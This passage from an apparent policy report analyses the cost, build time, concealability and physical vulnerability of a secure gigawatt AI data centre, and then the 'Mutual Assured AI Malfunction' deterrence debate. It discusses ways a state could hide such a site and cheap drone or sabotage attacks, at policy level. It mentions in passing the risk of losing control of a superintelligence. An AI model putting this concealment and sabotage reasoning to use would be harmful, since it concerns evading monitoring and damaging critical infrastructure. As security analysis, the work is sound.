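| Shielded racks | 7,700 at an assumed $50,000–$150,000 | 0.4–1.2 |
| Spare and duplicate systems | Assumed 5–10% of hardware | 1.9–3.9 |
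| **Isolation** | | **3–7** |
| **Total** | | **59–63** |

Isolation adds 5% to 13% to the purchase price for a state, compared with 15% to 28% for the mid-sized company. Guards and investigators also cost a state less in proportion to the site. A thousand of them at $300,000 each would cost $300 million a year, while annual wear and financing for the ordinary site would come to about $11.5 billion. In today's money, the whole site would cost roughly twice as much as the Manhattan Project.

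These figures could be too low, because nobody has publicly built a shielded hall of this size and contractors may charge more for something so unusual. They also exclude the cost of researchers, electricity and any air defence.

### How long it would take

The Energy Department expects construction at Paducah to finish in 2031, five years after it chose Brookfield, although Kimani gives 2032 for the phased build-out. Private companies have been faster. Amazon announced its New Carlisle site in April 2024, and the site had passed one gigawatt by November 2026, about two and a half years later.

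A secure site would take longer to build than New Carlisle. Accreditation alone can take 12 to 18 months or more, and large power transformers take about two and a half years to arrive, though some of this can overlap with construction. If a government decided to build at the end of 2026 and used accelerators already on the market, it might open a first hall in 2029 or 2030 and reach the full gigawatt between 2030 and 2032. Using accelerators with the new security features in the SL5 draft could delay this further, because designers have hardly begun work on them.

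By then a gigawatt may no longer be enough for a frontier site, so the government should leave room inside the outer fence for more shielded halls.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* describes the task force's goal as switching to SL5 within three to six months of a decision. In that time a prepared organisation could disconnect its outside lines, move researchers to on-site workstations, tighten access rules and start using couriers. Redesigning a chip, shielding a finished hall or properly vetting a thousand people would take longer, so that work has to start years earlier.

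The Task Force expects that, on the present path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5. A developer that waited until then to start on its best protection would already need it and would have less time than ever to stop and build it.

The cost estimates support building in physical security early. Closing a gigawatt site for six months to add shielding would cost about $5.8 billion in idle equipment. Including secure construction and shielded racks from the start would cost an estimated $1 billion to $3 billion. Even with only a 50% chance of needing them, that is about equal to or less than the expected loss from waiting. The case for buying spare machines early is weaker, because a developer can buy them later.

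### Could a state hide the site?

A gigawatt site is very hard to hide. Epoch AI's researchers find data centres through permits and company documents, then examine satellite images. They use the number and size of the cooling units to estimate how much heat the site can remove, and from that roughly how much electricity its computers use. Rahman concludes that frontier-scale sites cannot be hidden from satellite imagery and power-grid monitoring.

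A state could hide the data halls underground, but their heat would still be detectable. Almost all the electricity that enters a data centre leaves it as heat. Removing one gigawatt of heat by evaporation would take about 35 million litres of water a day. Discharged into a river, the same heat would warm a flow of 240 cubic metres per second by 1°C. Satellites with thermal cameras can detect warm water and warm roofs, and the large amount of excavated rock could also reveal the site.

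Intelligence agencies have used evidence of power supplies to find secret sites. In 1958, a Soviet magazine published a photograph of the control room for the power grid in the Urals. A CIA analyst and an American electricity expert used the diagram on the control room's wall, along with other clues, to work out how much power was reaching the region's secret nuclear plants. Modern analysts have far better images and can also look for new power lines, substations and gas pipelines.

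Chip purchases are another clue. A gigawatt would run about 700,000 H200s, and no middle power could import that many without the seller and the US government knowing. Smuggling would hardly supply enough. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. China could use its own chips, and outsiders would then have to estimate factory output and guess where the chips went.

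A state might do better to hide what a site is for. A satellite image can't show whether a building is used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The state could put a secret programme in two halls of a large commercial campus, or next to a power station or steelworks whose heat would mask some of its own. Epoch AI's database omits about half of the world's AI computing capacity, although much of that is probably in smaller sites. An intelligence agency would have better images, intercepted messages and perhaps an informant.

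Splitting the work among many small sites would hide it better, since each would be too small to stand out on the power grid. Rahman calculates that 101 sites with 16 accelerators each could match the computation used to train GPT-4, with about $91 million of hardware. Matching GPT-5 would take 2,880 sites and $2.3 billion of hardware. But at the GPT-5 scale, an efficient central site could train an equally good model with less than a third of the computation. The calculation also extrapolates from much smaller experiments and allows up to two years for training.

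This form of hiding conflicts with isolation. Rahman's small sites exchange updates over ordinary internet connections, so none is air-gapped, and together they hold many copies of at least part of the model. Guards could not protect 2,880 buildings as well as they could protect one. More people would also know about the programme, and Rahman lists whistleblower rewards and chip tracking among the best ways to expose it. A state would have to choose between a well-protected site that rivals could see and a hidden network that was much easier to break into.

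### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Armed forces attacked several data centres during 2026. The table lists cases that the operator confirmed or several news organisations reported.

| Date | Target | Attack | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Three Amazon sites in the UAE and Bahrain | Iranian drones | Structural, power and water damage; long outages |
| 23 September | MiroHost, Kyiv | Russian strike | Site destroyed |
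| October | Three Yandex sites in Russia | Ukrainian drones | Email, payments and navigation disrupted |
| October | Sberbank site under construction in Russia | Ukrainian strike | Extent unclear |
| 19 October | Datagroup, Ukraine | Russian ballistic missile | Equipment destroyed and site beyond repair, according to the company |

The March attack was the first confirmed military strike on a very large cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*. Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but the strikes disabled two of the UAE's three zones at once. Iran said it chose the Bahrain site because the site supported the US military. Amazon did not comment on this claim, and an Air Force contractor said that classified work at the relevant levels stayed in the United States.

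AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry’s vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) notes that the sites' guards, fences and cameras were meant to stop intruders, not missiles. Fire suppression caused some of the damage by soaking equipment that the drones had not hit. Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that Amazon's damaged sites were still offline in September.

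The Yandex strikes are more relevant to an AI programme. Mint's *Decoded* reports that the three sites housed supercomputers with Nvidia A100 accelerators, which Russia would struggle to replace because of export controls. Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia* reports that one target was a 63-megawatt campus in Kaluga. It is unclear how many accelerators the drones damaged. An attacker may not need to hit any, because damage to power or cooling can disable a site even if its servers are intact, as Mint notes.

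All these attacks would have worked equally well against an air-gapped site. An air gap may also make recovery harder, because the site can't continuously copy its data to a distant one. When MiroHost lost its building in Kyiv, it had computing capacity reserved in Poland, Czechia and Slovakia, and only about one customer in 20 suffered, according to Stokel-Walker in *Наше цифрове життя все більше залежить від дата-центрів. Як ми їх захищаємо?*, a Ukrainian version of a *Scientific American* article. Amazon could not recover data that customers had kept only at two of the damaged sites.

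An isolated developer can back up its data by courier. Everything needed to resume training a trillion-weight model takes up about 14 terabytes, which fits on a single disk. Daily deliveries to a distant vault would limit any loss of data to a day's work, although each copy would need the same protection as the original. Replacing hundreds of thousands of accelerators would take much longer than recovering the data.

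### Hardening and cheap sabotage

Operators can put screens around generators and cooling units, hang nets, and use radar and cameras to spot approaching drones. Stopping the drones is harder because, as Stokel-Walker notes, aviation law generally forbids companies to jam them or shoot them down without permission, and some newer drones send no radio signals to jam. A state can authorise these measures itself and provide air defence, which gives it a large advantage over a company.

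Even a good defence can fail against a large attack. If an enemy sent 50 drones against a defence that stopped 90% of them, about five would get through, and the chance of stopping them all would be 0.5%. Outside estimates put the cost of the kind of drones Iran makes at perhaps $20,000 to $50,000 each, so 50 would cost at most $2.5 million. Brookings also doubts that hardening a site, including by building underground, would reliably protect it against repeated waves of cheap drones or the loss of its power supply.

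Generating power on site, as planned at Paducah, removes the need for long transmission lines but not for the gas pipeline. Batteries can cover only a short interruption. An operator could store fuel and keep spare transformers in a separate place.

A saboteur may not need drones. The security consultancy Gladstone AI examined American AI data centres for *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), visiting one with former special forces personnel. It concluded that all the leading sites were vulnerable to cheap sabotage and theft. One attack, whose details the published version omits, would cost as little as $20,000 and could disable a $2 billion data centre for six months to a year.

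Outsiders can't check that estimate without the missing details, but the wider argument is easier to assess. Many important components come from China and have long waiting lists, so if China destroyed one, it could delay the repair by refusing to sell a replacement. Gladstone also heard of an attempted attack on a component at one American site that could have stopped the whole facility for months. If these accounts are right, spare parts are as important to a secure site as shielding.

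An air gap blocks some sabotage. A hacker abroad can't send harmful commands to isolated cooling controls, and would need an infected delivery or an insider, as at Natanz. But operators often leave building systems on ordinary networks so that suppliers can maintain them remotely. A site that isolated its accelerators but left its cooling pumps connected would remain vulnerable.

### Would rivals let the programme continue?

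Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then led the data company Scale AI, argue that rivals would not. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Their argument runs as follows:

1. A state that first built superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work, might dominate every other state. It might also lose control of the system, which would endanger everyone.
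2. Rivals would see either outcome as a threat to their survival, so they would try to stop the project before it succeeded.
3. They could do so fairly easily. They might begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on the training run, then attack power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre.
4. A state that expected this would hold back from trying to dominate the others.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that governments make this ladder of responses clear in advance, build data centres away from cities and consider inspections to avoid misunderstandings. They also argue against a secret crash programme, because rivals would notice it and respond.

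Several critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, argues that rivals could miss a breakthrough that came from better methods rather than more chips, or attack a harmless project by mistake. Satellite images can show how many cooling units a site has but not how good its models are. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney (2025), in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work*, add that the threat of sabotage is much less clear than the threat of nuclear retaliation, since sabotage may only delay a project and states have not agreed on what would justify it.

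Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence can work without perfect information or exact limits. They suggest watching for AI systems that take over the research on their successors, a change that spies inside a leading developer would have a fair chance of noticing. That is plausible for today's developers, whose security is modest, but less so for an SL5 site, which would be designed to keep spies out.

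Isolation could make the standoff more dangerous. A rival that could no longer read the programme's results might assume the worst. It would also lose the ability to spoil a training run with a quiet cyberattack that killed no one. If it still felt it had to act, it would have to rely on sabotage by insiders and suppliers or attack openly with force. But bombing a nuclear-armed state could start a war, and most governments would need to be very sure the programme was dangerous before taking that risk. A middle power without nuclear weapons or a firm ally would have less protection.

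The years of construction are a particular problem because rivals could see the site long before it worked. In 1981, Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started operating. The historian Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the raid led Iraq to begin a larger, secret nuclear weapons programme. An attack on an unfinished AI site might similarly delay a project but make its government more determined and harder to monitor.

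A state could reduce the suspicion by letting rivals verify a few facts without entering the protected rooms. For example, it could let them measure the site's total power use or count the chips that arrived. Rivals could then estimate the largest training run the site could perform, but would learn little about how it trained its models. Inspectors would still be a security risk, and they could not rule out a breakthrough in methods.
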